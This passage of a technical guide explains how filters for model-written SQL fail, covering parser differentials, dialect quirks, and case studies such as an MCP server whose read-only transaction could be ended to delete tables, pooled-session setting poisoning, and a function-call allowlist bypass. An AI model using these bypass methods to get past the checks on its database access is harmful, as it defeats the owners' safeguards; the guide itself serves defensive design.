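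A proof about two grammars also wouldn't cover what functions do, and it would hold for only one version of the engine. The theory is more useful as a guide to design, since it gives developers reasons to compare parse trees rather than accepted strings and to keep the filter's language simple. Developers can also find some disagreements by running generated texts through both parsers, but this can't prove that none remain.

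### Where parsers come apart

Ali and Smith describe 18 published examples of parser differentials and trace each to its causes. They picked cases with a clear public explanation, so the survey shows what can go wrong but not how often. Some of the differentials came from ordinary programming mistakes. For example, Android's package verifier read a length as a signed number, so a large value turned negative and the verifier checked different bytes from those the installer extracted. The other causes have more to do with design, and each can occur in a code filter.

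Two parsers may end the same piece of text at different places. A web shop in 2000 checked that the name of a requested file ended in "html", but the code that opened the file stopped reading at a null character earlier in the name. Parsers of code can likewise differ on what ends a string, a comment or a statement. A filter can refuse all control characters except tabs and line breaks with almost no loss, because ordinary queries don't need the others.

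One format can also contain another. Zoom sent chat messages as XML encoded in UTF-8, which stores some characters as several bytes. A malformed character could cause the server and the receiving program to parse the end of an XML tag at different places, so one message could arrive as two. SQL from a model always has a character encoding and may arrive inside JSON. Sassaman and colleagues describe PostgreSQL flaws from 2006 in which a checker that treated each byte as a character could accept a string that the server ended early. The filter should decode the text once, reject invalid encodings, and ensure that the database connection uses the same encoding.

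Many programs convert names to a standard form before comparing them. In a product from the network company F5, a front server and the server behind it simplified web addresses by different rules, so the front server forwarded requests it should have stopped. PostgreSQL reads unquoted `Orders` as the table `orders`, but `"Orders"` as a different table. A filter that lowercases every name before checking its allowlist approves both tables if the list includes `orders`.

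Sometimes both programs produce the same parse tree, but one ignores part of its meaning. A GitLab proxy was meant to rewrite one type of web request. The server behind it applied a header that changes a request's type, but the proxy did not check that header. The `nextval` query is a similar case.

JSON allows the same key to appear twice:

```json
{"sql": "SELECT region FROM orders", "sql": "SELECT amount FROM orders"}
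```

The JSON specification recommends unique keys but doesn't require them, so when a key is repeated, one parser may keep the first value and another the last. If the filter and the database tool each parse the model's reply, they can end up with different queries. Parsing the reply once and passing the extracted query to both avoids this, as does rejecting replies with duplicate keys.

If a filter asks a person to approve unclear code, that person can misread it too. In 2022, attackers sent a PDF with an attachment whose file name was written to look like part of the PDF program's own security prompt. Unicode characters that change the direction of text can also make source code look different on screen from what the compiler reads. An approval window should separate the code from the window's own text and display direction-changing characters as visible codes.

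Finally, the specification may be unclear, or there may be several. Developers disagree about whether the host part of an email address may contain an underscore, partly because three specifications are relevant. SQL has a standard, but each engine also has its own manual, and some engines deliberately depart from the standard, as MySQL does in its rule for comments. A filter written from the standard may therefore parse a query differently from the database that runs it.

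In many of these cases the text was invalid, and both parsers should have rejected it. Ali and Smith had to revise the usual definition of a differential, which assumed valid input. This is a good reason for a filter's author to prefer a strict parser to a forgiving one.

### What each kind of reader can miss

A developer has roughly six ways to read generated code:

| Reader | What it can miss |
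|---|---|
| Prefix or pattern match | Nesting, quotation marks, comments, further statements |
| Tokenizer | How the tokens combine |
| Multi-dialect parser | Differences between its version of a dialect and the engine's |
| The engine's own parser, used as a library | The engine's settings and catalog, and changes between versions |
| The engine itself | Whether a valid query meets the policy |
| A language model acting as judge | Anything, and not always the same things |

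Several research tools of the 2000s modeled an application's permitted queries as a regular language. Sassaman and colleagues found four places in PostgreSQL's grammar with nesting that such a model can't follow. A pattern can still be sound if it describes very little and has to match the entire text:

```
SELECT SUM\(amount\) FROM orders WHERE region = '[A-Za-z]+'
```

This pattern accepts only a single plain query containing one plain word. Patterns work badly when used to search for signs of danger in a language they can't parse.

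A tokenizer handles quotation marks and comments better, although shell code is hard even to tokenize. *Shell Language Processing* (2021) notes that spaces don't always separate the parts of a command, and found faults in both of the Bash-parsing libraries it considered. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) split more than two million shell shortcuts into commands and arguments but could not analyze them further, because even a full shell parser can't know how each command will interpret its arguments.

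For SQL, the convenient choice is a parser that covers many dialects. SQLGlot supports over 30, but its documentation describes it as "a transpiler, not a validator", meaning it is designed to translate between dialects. It is deliberately lenient and accepts some queries that real engines reject. This is harmless if the database returns an error, but dangerous if the database accepts the query and parses it differently from SQLGlot.

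If the developer doesn't specify a dialect, SQLGlot uses its own, which is designed as a superset of all the others. A superset may accept whatever any dialect accepts, but it can give `"region"` only one meaning, which will be wrong for some engines, so a filter should always specify the dialect. SQLGlot's core team maintains the MySQL and PostgreSQL dialects, while fixes for community-maintained dialects, such as Teradata, may take longer.

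*Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (An, Mahathevan and Rigger, 2026) tested several parsers on queries from the test suites of eight database engines. On the hardest dialect, the paper's own system parsed 138% more queries than SQLGlot, so SQLGlot parsed at most about 42% of them. Test suites are full of unusual features, so SQLGlot should parse a much larger share of a sales assistant's queries. In a filter that fails closed, a failed parse only causes a false rejection. A successful parse that produces the wrong tree is worse, and parse rates don't measure how often that happens.

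Using the engine's own parser avoids most of this. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a 2005 tool that starts with a set of known good queries and cuts PostgreSQL's grammar down to the rules those queries use. It generates a parser from those rules and pairs it with PostgreSQL's own lexer. The filter parses a query as the database does and rejects any structure that the good queries lack. Rival tools used other SQL grammars, without proof that they matched the database's. But Dejector depends on one particular revision of PostgreSQL's parser, so the developer has to rebuild it with each upgrade.

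The engine has the right version, settings and catalog. A developer can ask it to prepare a query without running it, but it usually returns only an error or confirmation, not a parse tree to compare with the policy. The engine is therefore better suited to enforcing the policy through account permissions than to parsing queries for a separate filter.

The remaining option is a language model. An and colleagues decided against asking one for the syntax tree directly, because models handle deeply nested structures poorly and there is no universal SQL grammar to check the result against. In one of their examples, a model could mistake an `AND` inside a larger expression for the outermost operator. Their system tries an ordinary parser first, uses the model only to split the parts that fail, and checks each split. They still call this a best-effort approach and leave correctness-critical uses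 to future work. Newer models will make fewer of these mistakes, but a model judge has no fixed grammar to compare with the database's, and an attacker can write instructions to it in a comment.

A model judge can still be useful if it can only refuse queries. If a query must pass both a sound filter and the model, the filter's guarantee holds however badly the model performs, and the model may catch a query that is permitted but strange. The guarantee is lost if the model can overrule the filter's refusal. Likewise, when two filters enforce the same policy and both must accept a query, only one of them needs to be sound.

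### Shrinking the language

LangSec advises developers to reduce the input language to the simplest class that will do the job. O'Connor follows this advice about as far as it goes. CBCL is a language for messages between AI agents, meant to replace free text and loosely specified JSON. It has eight core message types, and a message looks like this:

```
(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

Agents can teach each other new message types. Each is a template that expands once into core messages, without recursion and within declared size limits, and no template may redefine a core type. O'Connor used the proof checker Lean to prove that the parser accepts exactly the specified grammar and that the language stays deterministic context-free however many extensions an agent installs. The proofs don't cover the faster implementation meant for everyday use, which is instead tested against the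 proved parser. This implementation is fast despite the strict checking, processing a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds.

The drawback is that the templates can't flatten a nested list, calculate a checksum over other fields or add up the items on an invoice. The sales assistant mostly adds things up. A CBCL agent could still send a request for total sales by region, but, as with the action-selector pattern, a programmer would first have to write the code that answers it.

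CBCL also guarantees only the syntax. Two correct parsers should build the same tree for a message, but the guarantee doesn't cover what a tool then does with that tree. O'Connor argues that the design addresses a root cause of prompt injection, because the parser always keeps instructions separate from data. The parser does keep them separate, but the sentence inside a `tell` message is ordinary English, so instructions planted in it can still work if a language model reads it.

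A small part of SQL is a better compromise for the sales assistant:

```
query → SELECT items FROM orders where group
items → item | item , items
item  → region | amount | SUM ( amount ) | AVG ( amount )
where → nothing | WHERE region = word
group → nothing | GROUP BY region
```

Here `word` stands for letters between single quotation marks. The grammar has no comments, double quotation marks, dollar signs or nesting, so disagreements over those features can't arise. It allows queries for total and average sales by region, but not for which region has grown fastest since last year. Before settling on a grammar like this, the developer can collect a few hundred queries that the model has written for real questions and count how many the grammar accepts.

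Users will ask for more features, and the developer will extend the grammar. LangSec warns that features added this way can change the class of the language without anyone noticing. For example, the grammar above is regular, but adding a single rule that allows one query inside another would make it context-free, and a pattern match would no longer be enough to check it.

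## Matching the filter to the SQL dialect, settings and driver

A grammar that allows only totals and averages by region depends very little on which database runs the query. Most teams want more SQL features than that, and the engine's rules matter more with each one they add. The developer then has to find out exactly what will run the queries and set the filter's parser to match.

### Recording what runs the query

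The name of the product isn't enough. The developer also needs the version, the settings in force on the connection, and the way the driver sends the text. For the sales assistant, the record might look like this:

```
engine        PostgreSQL 18
settings      standard_conforming_strings = on
              client_encoding = UTF8
              search_path = sales
driver        Psycopg 3, always as a prepared statement
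connection    closed after each query
```

The settings should come from a live connection that the application has opened, because a configuration file shows only the server's defaults. As PostgreSQL's account of its message flow explains, a client can send settings of its own when it connects, and these become the defaults for that session. Three commands show what the session really uses:

```sql
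SELECT version();
SHOW standard_conforming_strings;
SHOW search_path;
```

In MySQL, the equivalent is `SELECT @@version, @@SESSION.sql_mode;`. The *SQL mode* is a group of switches, some of which change the syntax. According to MySQL's *Server SQL Modes*, each application can choose a mode for its own session, so an administrator who checks the mode in a separate session may see a different one.

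Some parsers let the developer choose a dialect but not the settings that go with it. For example, a parser might support MySQL but have no option for the mode in which double quotes mark names. The application can then set the database session to the mode the parser uses before any generated SQL arrives, or the filter can refuse every query that contains a double quote.

The application should repeat these commands whenever it opens a connection, and stop if the results differ from the record. If an administrator changes a setting, the assistant will then stop working and users will quickly report the problem. Without the check, the filter would keep approving queries under the wrong rules.

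### Differences that change the meaning

The dialect differences in this table can change what a query does while still letting it run. Many other differences only produce errors. The entries for the three engines assume default settings.

| Feature | PostgreSQL | MySQL | SQLite | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dashes | Comment | Comment only before whitespace or a control character | Comment | No setting |
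| `#` | Operator on the bits of two numbers | Comment | Error | No setting |
| Block comment inside another | Allowed | Usually not allowed | Not allowed | No setting |
| Double quotes | Name | String | Name if one matches, otherwise string | MySQL: `ANSI_QUOTES`; SQLite: an option of the build or connection |
| Backslash in a plain string | Ordinary character | Starts an escape sequence | Ordinary character | PostgreSQL up to 18: `standard_conforming_strings`; MySQL: `NO_BACKSLASH_ESCAPES` |
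| Two vertical bars | Join two strings | Logical "or" | Join two strings | MySQL: `PIPES_AS_CONCAT` |
| `/*! ... */` | Comment | Code that runs | Comment | MySQL: a version number in the comment |

The first row is the rule behind `SELECT 5--1`. The hash sign gives a similar result:

```sql
SELECT 5 # 1;
```

`SELECT 5 # 1` returns 5 in MySQL, which ignores everything after the hash sign as a comment, but 4 in PostgreSQL, where the hash sign is the bitwise XOR operator.

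Block comments start with `/*` and end with `*/`. In PostgreSQL they nest, so each opening mark needs its own closing mark (PostgreSQL manual, chapter on lexical structure). In SQLite, the first closing mark ends the comment, however many opening marks came before it. Winand's *SQL Comments, Please!* compares ten engines and lists five that don't nest comments, including Oracle and BigQuery.

```sql
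SELECT amount /* in euros /* before tax */ as stored */ FROM orders;
```

PostgreSQL returns the amounts. SQLite ends the comment after "before tax", tries to parse the rest as SQL and reports an error. If the leftover words had been valid SQL, a filter that nests comments would have skipped code that the database runs.

MySQL even has comments that are meant to run. A developer can put a MySQL-only feature in one, and other databases will skip it:

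```sql
SELECT 1 /*! + 1 */;
```

This query returns 2 in MySQL and 1 in PostgreSQL. According to MySQL's *Comments*, the opening `/*!` can also include a version number. A comment that starts with `/*!80406` runs only on version 8.4.6 or later, so upgrading the server can change what the same text does.

MariaDB, which began as a fork of MySQL, has its own executable comments. The query `SELECT 2 /*M! +1 */` returns 2 in MySQL and 3 in MariaDB, according to MariaDB's documentation. MariaDB also skips MySQL-style comments with version numbers from 50700 to 99999, because they mark features that MariaDB may lack. If a developer sets the filter to MySQL but runs the queries on MariaDB, the filter will skip some code that MariaDB runs and inspect some that it ignores.

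Generated queries don't need comments, so the simplest policy is to refuse any query that contains one. The filter can do this without parsing by refusing any text that contains `--`, `#` or `/*`, even inside a string. This blocks a few harmless queries, such as a search for a customer whose name contains a hash sign, but it doesn't depend on the filter and the database identifying the same string boundaries.

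### Quotes and vertical bars

In SQLite, the meaning of double quotes depends on what the database contains. Suppose the model misspells a column:

```sql
SELECT "regoin" FROM orders;
```

PostgreSQL reports that the column doesn't exist. SQLite finds no column with that name, so it treats the text as a string and returns "regoin" once per order. The filter can't predict this without a current list of the table's columns. SQLite's list of its own quirks calls the behavior a "misfeature". SQLite's developers added it for compatibility with an early version of MySQL and keep it because so many applications rely on it.

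SQLite can treat an unrecognized double-quoted name as a string, and since 2019 an application has been able to switch this feature off for each connection. SQLite's command-line program has had it off by default since 2023, but that change didn't cover other programs that use SQLite. A developer who tries a query with a misspelled, double-quoted column name on the command line may therefore see an error, while the application gets the misspelled name as text in every row. Node.js's SQLite driver has a separate option for this, listed in Bun's *sqlite.DatabaseSyncOptions.enableDoubleQuotedStringLiterals*. The quickest way to check the setting is to run `SELECT "no_such_name";` through the application's own connection. An error means that the feature is off.

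Vertical bars can change which rows a query returns:

```sql
SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE region = 'north' || 'east';
```

```
PostgreSQL and SQLite       MySQL, default mode

equals                      or
├── region                  ├── equals
└── join                    │   ├── region
    ├── 'north'             │   └── 'north'
    └── 'east'              └── 'east'
```

PostgreSQL joins the strings "north" and "east" and returns orders from the region "northeast". MySQL looks for orders where the region is "north" or the string "east" is true. It treats "east" as false, so it returns only the orders from "north". If the policy limits a salesperson to orders from the northeast, a filter that follows PostgreSQL's rule will approve the query, but MySQL will return another region's orders.

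Two engines can parse a query into the same tree and still return different results. Every parser builds the same tree for `SELECT 1 = '1'`, but SQLite returns false because it treats a number and a string as unequal, while the other major engines convert one type to the other and return true. A filter that relies on a condition in the query, such as one that limits results to a single region, has to account for these conversions.

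Even within one SQL dialect, two names that look different can refer to the same table. PostgreSQL's standard build cuts names off after 63 bytes, and a query can spell a quoted name with numeric character codes. A denylist could miss one of a table's names. An allowlist that compares names exactly as they appear would at worst refuse a permitted query.

### Settings that change the language

Backslashes need the most care of anything in the table, because a backslash before a quotation mark can determine whether a string ends there. If the filter and the database interpret the backslash differently, one will treat the text that follows as code and the other will treat it as part of the string.

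MySQL has a mode called ANSI, after the body that first standardized SQL, and a developer might assume that a filter for standard SQL will suit a server in that mode. MySQL's manual shows that ANSI mode makes double quotes mark names and vertical bars join strings. It leaves the backslash rule alone. When d di (2008), in *ANSI does not include NO_BACKSLASH_ESCAPES*, ran this query in ANSI mode, MySQL returned one backslash:

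```sql
SELECT '\\';
```

The SQL standard calls for two. MySQL's developers closed the report as "Won't fix", so a filter for such a server needs to apply the standard's rule for double quotes and MySQL's rule for backslashes.

PostgreSQL used to have the same problem. Its `standard_conforming_strings` setting controls whether a backslash in a plain string is an ordinary character. According to PostgreSQL's *Version and Platform Compatibility*, the setting has been on by default since version 9.1 and was off before that, so a developer who consults an old edition of the manual will get the wrong default.

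In December 2025 the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane proposed removing the option to turn `standard_conforming_strings` off. Lane (2025) pointed out in *Can we remove support for standard_conforming_strings = off yet?* that a program that prepares strings for one setting is open to SQL injection if the server uses the other. Lane also objected on principle to a parser that depends on settings people can change while the server runs. The main worry was that old backups made with the setting off won't load properly into a server that no longer supports it. Nobody opposed the change, and Lane committed it in January 2026.

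PostgreSQL 19, released on November 19, 2026, therefore always has the setting on. A developer who upgrades can remove that line from the record, but anyone on version 18 or earlier still has to check the setting. Strings that start with E, as in `E'north'`, use backslash escapes in every version, so the filter has to recognize or refuse them.

The same release shows why the filter needs review when the database is upgraded. The notes for version 19 (PostgreSQL, 2026) list a new command, `REPACK`, that rebuilds a table's storage. A denylist written for version 18 wouldn't include it.

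Generated SQL can also change settings. An allowlist that contains only `SELECT` blocks the `SET` command, but some functions can change settings from inside a `SELECT`, so the filter has to check function calls as well.

### Apache Superset

Superset, an open-source program for exploring and charting data, shows how hard it is to keep such a filter correct across many databases. People write the queries themselves on its SQL Lab page, and an administrator can make a connection read-only. Like the sales assistant's filter, Superset then has to determine whether a query would change data.

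In December 2024 the Superset project disclosed a flaw in how the software decides whether a SQL statement is read-only. A user could craft a PostgreSQL write statement that Superset misclassified as read-only and executed. Version 4.1.0 fixed the flaw. According to *CVE-2024-55633 Detail* (2024), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the flaw didn't affect connections to other databases or PostgreSQL connections that used a read-only database account, which the entry recommends.

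By June 2025 Superset's developers had moved all of its SQL parsing to SQLGlot. Beto de Almeida, who announced the change, said it took almost six months and 18 sets of changes, with about 600 lines of code and 800 lines of tests. Superset uses the parser to find which tables a query reads, to detect functions that could expose data, and to add row limits and access conditions to queries. All parsing now goes through two classes, one for a script and one for a single statement, so replacing the parser would affect only those two.

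Parsing also became dialect-specific. Of the 60 engines Superset supports, 41 had a dedicated dialect. De Almeida wrote three of those dialects during the project, one for Druid and two for Firebolt.

In February 2026 the project disclosed a second flaw in its read-only check, again on PostgreSQL connections. Superset blocked ordinary `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` statements but missed some specially crafted ones (Gaspar, 2026, *CVE-2026-23984*). Version 6.0.0 fixed the flaw, which affected every earlier version.

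The published record doesn't show that SQLGlot caused or fixed the second flaw. Neither Gaspar's advisory nor NVD's *CVE-2026-23984 Detail* (2026) identifies the parser at fault. The affected versions include years of releases from before the move to SQLGlot, which suggests that the older parsing code was at least partly responsible. This is weak evidence, though, because advisories often list every earlier version even if nobody has tested them all. The parser may also have built the right tree while Superset's own code failed to check all of it.

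In both cases, tests using ordinary write statements would probably have passed, because Superset recognized the usual commands but missed unusual ones. PostgreSQL was also among SQLGlot's best-supported databases, so the read-only account is still needed even when the dialect is well maintained.

Beto's announcement doesn't explain what Superset does for the 19 engines without a dialect. Those engines would get SQLGlot's generic dialect unless Superset's developers arranged something else. An auditor can check by looking up the engine in the Superset code that assigns dialects. A new filter should treat a missing dialect as a failure to parse. The filter can refuse the query, or the developers can rely on account permissions for that engine and not describe the filter as protection.

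### One statement or several

A developer can have the database reject writes instead of trying to recognize them in the SQL. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL did this and still had a flaw, because its design did not match how much SQL the database driver accepted in one request.

The MCP server let a model list a database's tables and run queries. It put each query inside a *transaction*, a group of statements that the database keeps or undoes together:

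```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

The model supplied only the middle line. PostgreSQL refuses ordinary writes while a read-only transaction is open, so a generated `DELETE` would have produced an error.

The code relied on the middle line being a single statement, but the driver accepted several, separated by semicolons. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that the generated text could first end the transaction and then write, and PostgreSQL would run the write without the read-only restriction. The server's own `ROLLBACK` then came too late and produced only a warning. In the demonstration, the database lost all its tables.

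Counting semicolons wouldn't have solved this:

```sql
SELECT 'north; south';
```

A query with a semicolon inside a string can still be a single statement. To tell that semicolon from one that ends a statement, the MCP server would have needed to follow PostgreSQL's rules for quotation marks, backslashes, dollar signs and comments. It would then have become one more parser that could parse a query differently from the database.

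The two ways of sending a query to PostgreSQL offer a better fix. With the *simple* protocol, the driver sends the whole text in one message, and the server runs every statement in it until one fails. The statements run as a single transaction, or as part of one already open, unless the text contains its own transaction commands. If a command in the text closes the open transaction, the server starts a new one for any remaining statements.

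The *extended* protocol divides the work into steps:

1. A Parse message carries the text. The server parses it and stores the result as a *prepared statement*.
2. A Bind message supplies values for any placeholders.
3. An Execute message runs the statement and can cap the number of rows that come back.
4. A Sync message marks the end of the sequence.

The server enforces the extended protocol's one-statement limit at step 1, so it rejects a second statement before running anything. PostgreSQL's developers set this limit because allowing several commands in one prepared statement would have complicated the protocol, but it also works as a safeguard.

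Datadog's patch makes the driver use a prepared statement. The MCP server still relies on each request holding one statement, but PostgreSQL's parser now enforces this. A request could still contain only a command that ends the transaction, but no other statement could follow it in that request.

If the driver exposes the row cap in step 3, an application can use it to limit result size without adding a `LIMIT` to text that the filter has already approved.

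Psycopg, the sales assistant's driver, also accepts several statements in one call if the call passes no values and doesn't request a prepared statement. That is why the record at the start of this section specifies prepared statements. A developer can test any driver with a harmless pair:

```sql
SELECT 1; SELECT 2;
```

The test should check for an error rather than a missing second result, because some drivers run both statements and return only the first result.

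Even when each request holds one statement, the protection from a read-only transaction depends on the database version. PostgreSQL's `postgres_fdw` extension lets users work with tables on another server as if they were local. Before version 19, a read-only transaction could still change rows in those tables. Version 19 passes the read-only status to the other server, according to PostgreSQL's release notes.

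### Connections that keep their settings

Opening a database connection takes time, so many applications keep a *pool* of open connections and lend one out for each request. Each connection's session keeps its state between requests, so if one request changes a setting, a later request from another user may inherit the change.

Datadog Security Labs showed this with the same MCP server. A request ended the transaction and then set the session's statement timeout to one millisecond. Later queries on that connection failed if they took longer, no matter who sent them. By default, the pool discarded a connection only after it had been idle for ten seconds, so the setting could last on a busy server. Restricting the database account doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary account can change many of its own session's settings.

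A request that changes the SQL mode or search path is a bigger problem for a filter than one that sets a short time limit, which is a nuisance. The change affects how the database interprets the next request, but the filter still checks that request against the old settings.

The prepared statement blocks the attack Datadog demonstrated, because that attack needed two statements in one request. PostgreSQL also undoes a setting change when it rolls back the transaction that made it. But some state survives a rollback, including certain locks and prepared statements. A named prepared statement normally lasts until the session ends, and a program has to close it before reusing its name.

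Datadog's patch gives every prepared statement the same name, so a second query on the same connection would clash with the first. To prevent this, the patch also destroys the connection after every request. The next query starts in a new session with default settings and no leftover statements.

This requires a new connection for each query, but the delay is hardly noticeable when a model has just spent several seconds writing the SQL. A busier application can keep its pool and run PostgreSQL's `DISCARD ALL` between requests, which resets most of the session's state. Developers should also check for a separate pooling program between the application and the database, because it may keep the database session open after the application closes its connection and reuse it for another client.

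Installed copies of the MCP server remained vulnerable after its source code was fixed. A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the server's first release in November 2024, and Datadog reported it independently in April 2025, with a patch. The software company Zed Industries fixed its own version on the day it received the patch. Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the project on May 29, 2025, but never published a corrected package. In August 2025, people were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. An auditor who read only the repository would have found the fix, so the record should also include the installed version of any MCP server.

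## Checking every part of the syntax tree

A filter can use PostgreSQL's own parser, in the right version and with the right settings, and still approve a query that breaks the policy. The parser only builds the tree, and the filter's own code then has to go through it and decide what each node will do when the query runs. That code may skip part of the tree or misjudge a node it examines, and either mistake violates one of the five conditions for soundness.

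### Two function calls in one query

This query calls two functions. `generate_series` produces the numbers 1 to 3, and `sqrt` takes the square root of each:

```sql
SELECT sqrt(n) FROM generate_series(1, 3) AS n;
```

The two calls look alike in the text, but PostgreSQL's parser stores them differently. Without its empty fields, the tree looks like this:

```
SelectStmt
├── targetList
│   └── ResTarget
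│       └── FuncCall: sqrt
│           └── ColumnRef: n
└── fromClause
    └── RangeFunction
        ├── functions
        │   └── list
        │       ├── FuncCall: generate_series
        │       │   ├── A_Const: 1
        │       │   └── A_Const: 3
        │       └── column definitions: none
        └── alias: n
```

A `FuncCall` node represents an ordinary function call. When a function takes the place of a table in the `FROM` clause, the parser wraps the call in a `RangeFunction` node, which can also hold table properties such as an alias. In PostgreSQL's source code, `RangeFunction` has no field for a function name. It holds a list, because a query can combine several functions in one `FROM` item, and each entry is another list whose first element is the call. Code that searches lists but not lists inside lists will never reach `generate_series`.

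Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source MCP server from Crystal DBA, failed to check function names in this position. Its restricted mode runs queries in read-only transactions and compares function names with an allowlist. *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (Callahan, 2026) reports that it compared names only at `FuncCall` nodes and let `RangeFunction` nodes through unchecked. The published accounts don't explain why the check never reached the `FuncCall` inside, but the extra level of list nesting may be the reason.

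The flaw, CVE-2026-85620, let a query call functions that read files on the database server. The read-only transaction didn't prevent this, because reading a file changes nothing in the database. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity. George Chen reported it on June 6, 2026, and the proposed fix was still unmerged three months later. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) lists every version up to 0.3.0 as affected and lists no fixed release.

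WeKnora, a framework for searching documents with a language model, had a similar gap in a different part of the tree. Its SQL validator didn't look inside array expressions or row expressions, which group several values together, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-30860 Detail* (2026). A harmless array expression looks like this:

```sql
SELECT ARRAY[lower(region), upper(region)] FROM orders;
```

The parser creates one node for the array and puts the two function calls beneath it. A validator that approves the array without visiting its elements checks neither function. In WeKnora, an attacker without an account could use this gap to run code on the database server. Version 0.2.12 fixed it. PT Security's *PT-2026-23803* describes the necessary change as inspecting both kinds of expression recursively, at every level.

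Adding `RangeFunction`, arrays and rows to a list of places to search would fix these two filters, but SQL allows expressions almost everywhere. A `FuncCall` node alone has four fields that can contain other expressions: the arguments, an `ORDER BY` inside the call, a `FILTER` condition and an `OVER` clause.

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FILTER (WHERE lower(region) = 'north') FROM orders;
```

`COUNT(*)` has no arguments, so a filter that looks only there will miss the call to `lower`.

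### A complete walk

It is safer to visit everything and let the parser's own definitions determine what "everything" means:

1. List every node type that the parser can produce, with its fields.
2. For each type that users need, work out what it does and write a rule for it.
3. Start at the top of the tree and visit every field of every node.
4. Refuse the query on reaching a node type without a rule.
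5. Repeat the exercise whenever the parser changes.

In Python, the walk itself can be short:

```python
def check(value):
    if isinstance(value, (list, tuple)):
        for item in value:
            check(item)
    elif isinstance(value, Node):
        rule = RULES.get(type(value))
        if rule is None or fields(value) != rule.fields:
            raise Refused(value)
        rule.check(value)
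        for name in fields(value):
            check(getattr(value, name))
    elif not isinstance(value, (str, int, float, bool, type(None))):
        raise Refused(value)
```

`RULES` has one entry for each permitted node type, and `fields` returns the names of all fields the type defines. The rules for `FuncCall` and table references check the function or table name against an allowlist. Many rules have nothing to check, because the node is harmless if its children are. The walk recurses into nested lists, so it reaches `generate_series` without special treatment of `FROM`. If the walk crashes, for example because a query is too deeply nested, the application must treat the crash as a refusal.

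A sales assistant probably needs rules for about twenty node types. The filter will then refuse some unwanted features without anyone having to anticipate them. `SELECT ... INTO` creates a table, and `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` locks rows so that other users can't change them. Each adds its own node to the tree, and the filter refuses the query when it reaches that node because it has no rule for it.

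The filter needs to check fields because a parser upgrade can add one to a node type that already has a rule. For example, PostgreSQL 19 lets some window functions, which calculate over neighboring rows, skip missing values, and the parser records this in a new `FuncCall` field called `ignore_nulls`. The new field is harmless, but a filter that compares only node types wouldn't detect it. A filter that also compares fields rejects every function call after the upgrade until somebody reviews the change and updates the rule.

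PostgreSQL's developers maintain similar code, and it is easy to get wrong. In June 2026, the project's tests ran only 153 of the 541 lines in the server's function for walking newly parsed trees, according to PostgreSQL's *differential code coverage report*. In March 2026, the developers added graph queries, which search tables as a network of linked items. A related function, which copies and modifies trees, had no cases for three of the new node types. Eisentraut reports in *pgsql* that such queries caused an "unrecognized node type" error whenever they reached that code. An error was the right outcome for a node that the code couldn't handle, and a filter should behave the same way.

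According to VictoriaMetrics, the developers withdrew graph queries from PostgreSQL 19 on September 7. A filter's list of node types should therefore come from the final release, not a test version.

### Conditions that a query must contain

Finding a node anywhere in the tree is enough to enforce a ban, but it isn't enough to enforce a requirement. Suppose a salesperson may see only orders from the north, and the filter requires the condition `region = 'north'`:

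```sql
SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE region = 'north' OR amount > 1000;
```

The query contains the required condition, but the `OR` lets in large orders from every region. HeimdaLLM's *SQL*, the documentation of a tool that checks model-written queries, describes a filter that starts at the top of the `WHERE` clause and accepts the required condition only if every logical operator on the path down to it is an `AND`.

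The rule has to hold separately for every part of the query that reads the table. *pgwarden-mcp*, described by gokiwitech, is a modified version of Postgres MCP Pro that checks each subquery and each half of a `UNION` on its own. It also accepts only comparisons with values written in the query, because a condition such as `region IS NOT NULL` mentions the right column but may exclude no rows. But it doesn't check which value the query uses, so a salesperson from the north could ask for the south's rows. To enforce the sales policy, the filter would need to identify the person asking and compare the value with that person's region.

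### What a SELECT can do

The type of the top-level statement doesn't reliably show whether a query writes data. According to PostgreSQL's *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, the `WITH` clause of a `SELECT` can contain an `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` or `MERGE`. The top node is still `SelectStmt`, so a filter that checks only that node will approve the write. A filter that checks every node finds the nested write and refuses it, although it can still misjudge individual nodes.

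Functions are harder to judge because the tree contains only their names. Suppose the company wants to know which regions its staff ask about, and a developer writes a function that returns a region's total and records the request:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION region_total(r text) RETURNS numeric
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
BEGIN ATOMIC
  INSERT INTO lookups (region) VALUES (r);
  SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE region = r;
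END;
```

The assistant can now run this:

```sql
SELECT region_total('north');
```

The tree has one function call and one string, and nothing in it reveals the `INSERT`. The words `SECURITY DEFINER` make the function run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. The account `sales_reader` may have no permission to write to `lookups`, but in an ordinary transaction the query adds a row anyway. By default, every account may call a new function, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION*. PostgreSQL can list all the functions that run with their owner's rights:

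```sql
SELECT oid::regprocedure FROM pg_proc WHERE prosecdef;
```

An auditor should read the code of any that the assistant's account can call.

A *trigger* is a function that the database runs automatically when a table changes. In PostgreSQL, a `SELECT` doesn't set off triggers by itself, but the `INSERT` inside `region_total` would also set off any insert trigger on `lookups`.

A query with no function calls can still run a function. A table may have a *row-level security policy*, a condition that the database adds to queries on that table and that can call functions. A view, which is a stored query that people use like a table, can also call functions. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* warns that functions, triggers and these policies let one user plant code that others run unintentionally. Before adding a name to the table allowlist, the developer should check whether it refers to a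 view and which policies apply to it.

PostgreSQL also labels functions by how they behave. A function with side effects must be labeled `VOLATILE`, which is the default, while `STABLE` and `IMMUTABLE` indicate that a function can't modify the database. These labels can help a developer draw up a list of functions to review, but the filter shouldn't rely on them to decide which functions to permit. PostgreSQL forbids `STABLE` and `IMMUTABLE` functions to contain SQL commands other than `SELECT`, but its manual calls this "not a completely bulletproof test", because they can still call a volatile function that writes. Rejecting every `VOLATILE` function would also block harmless ones such as `random()`.

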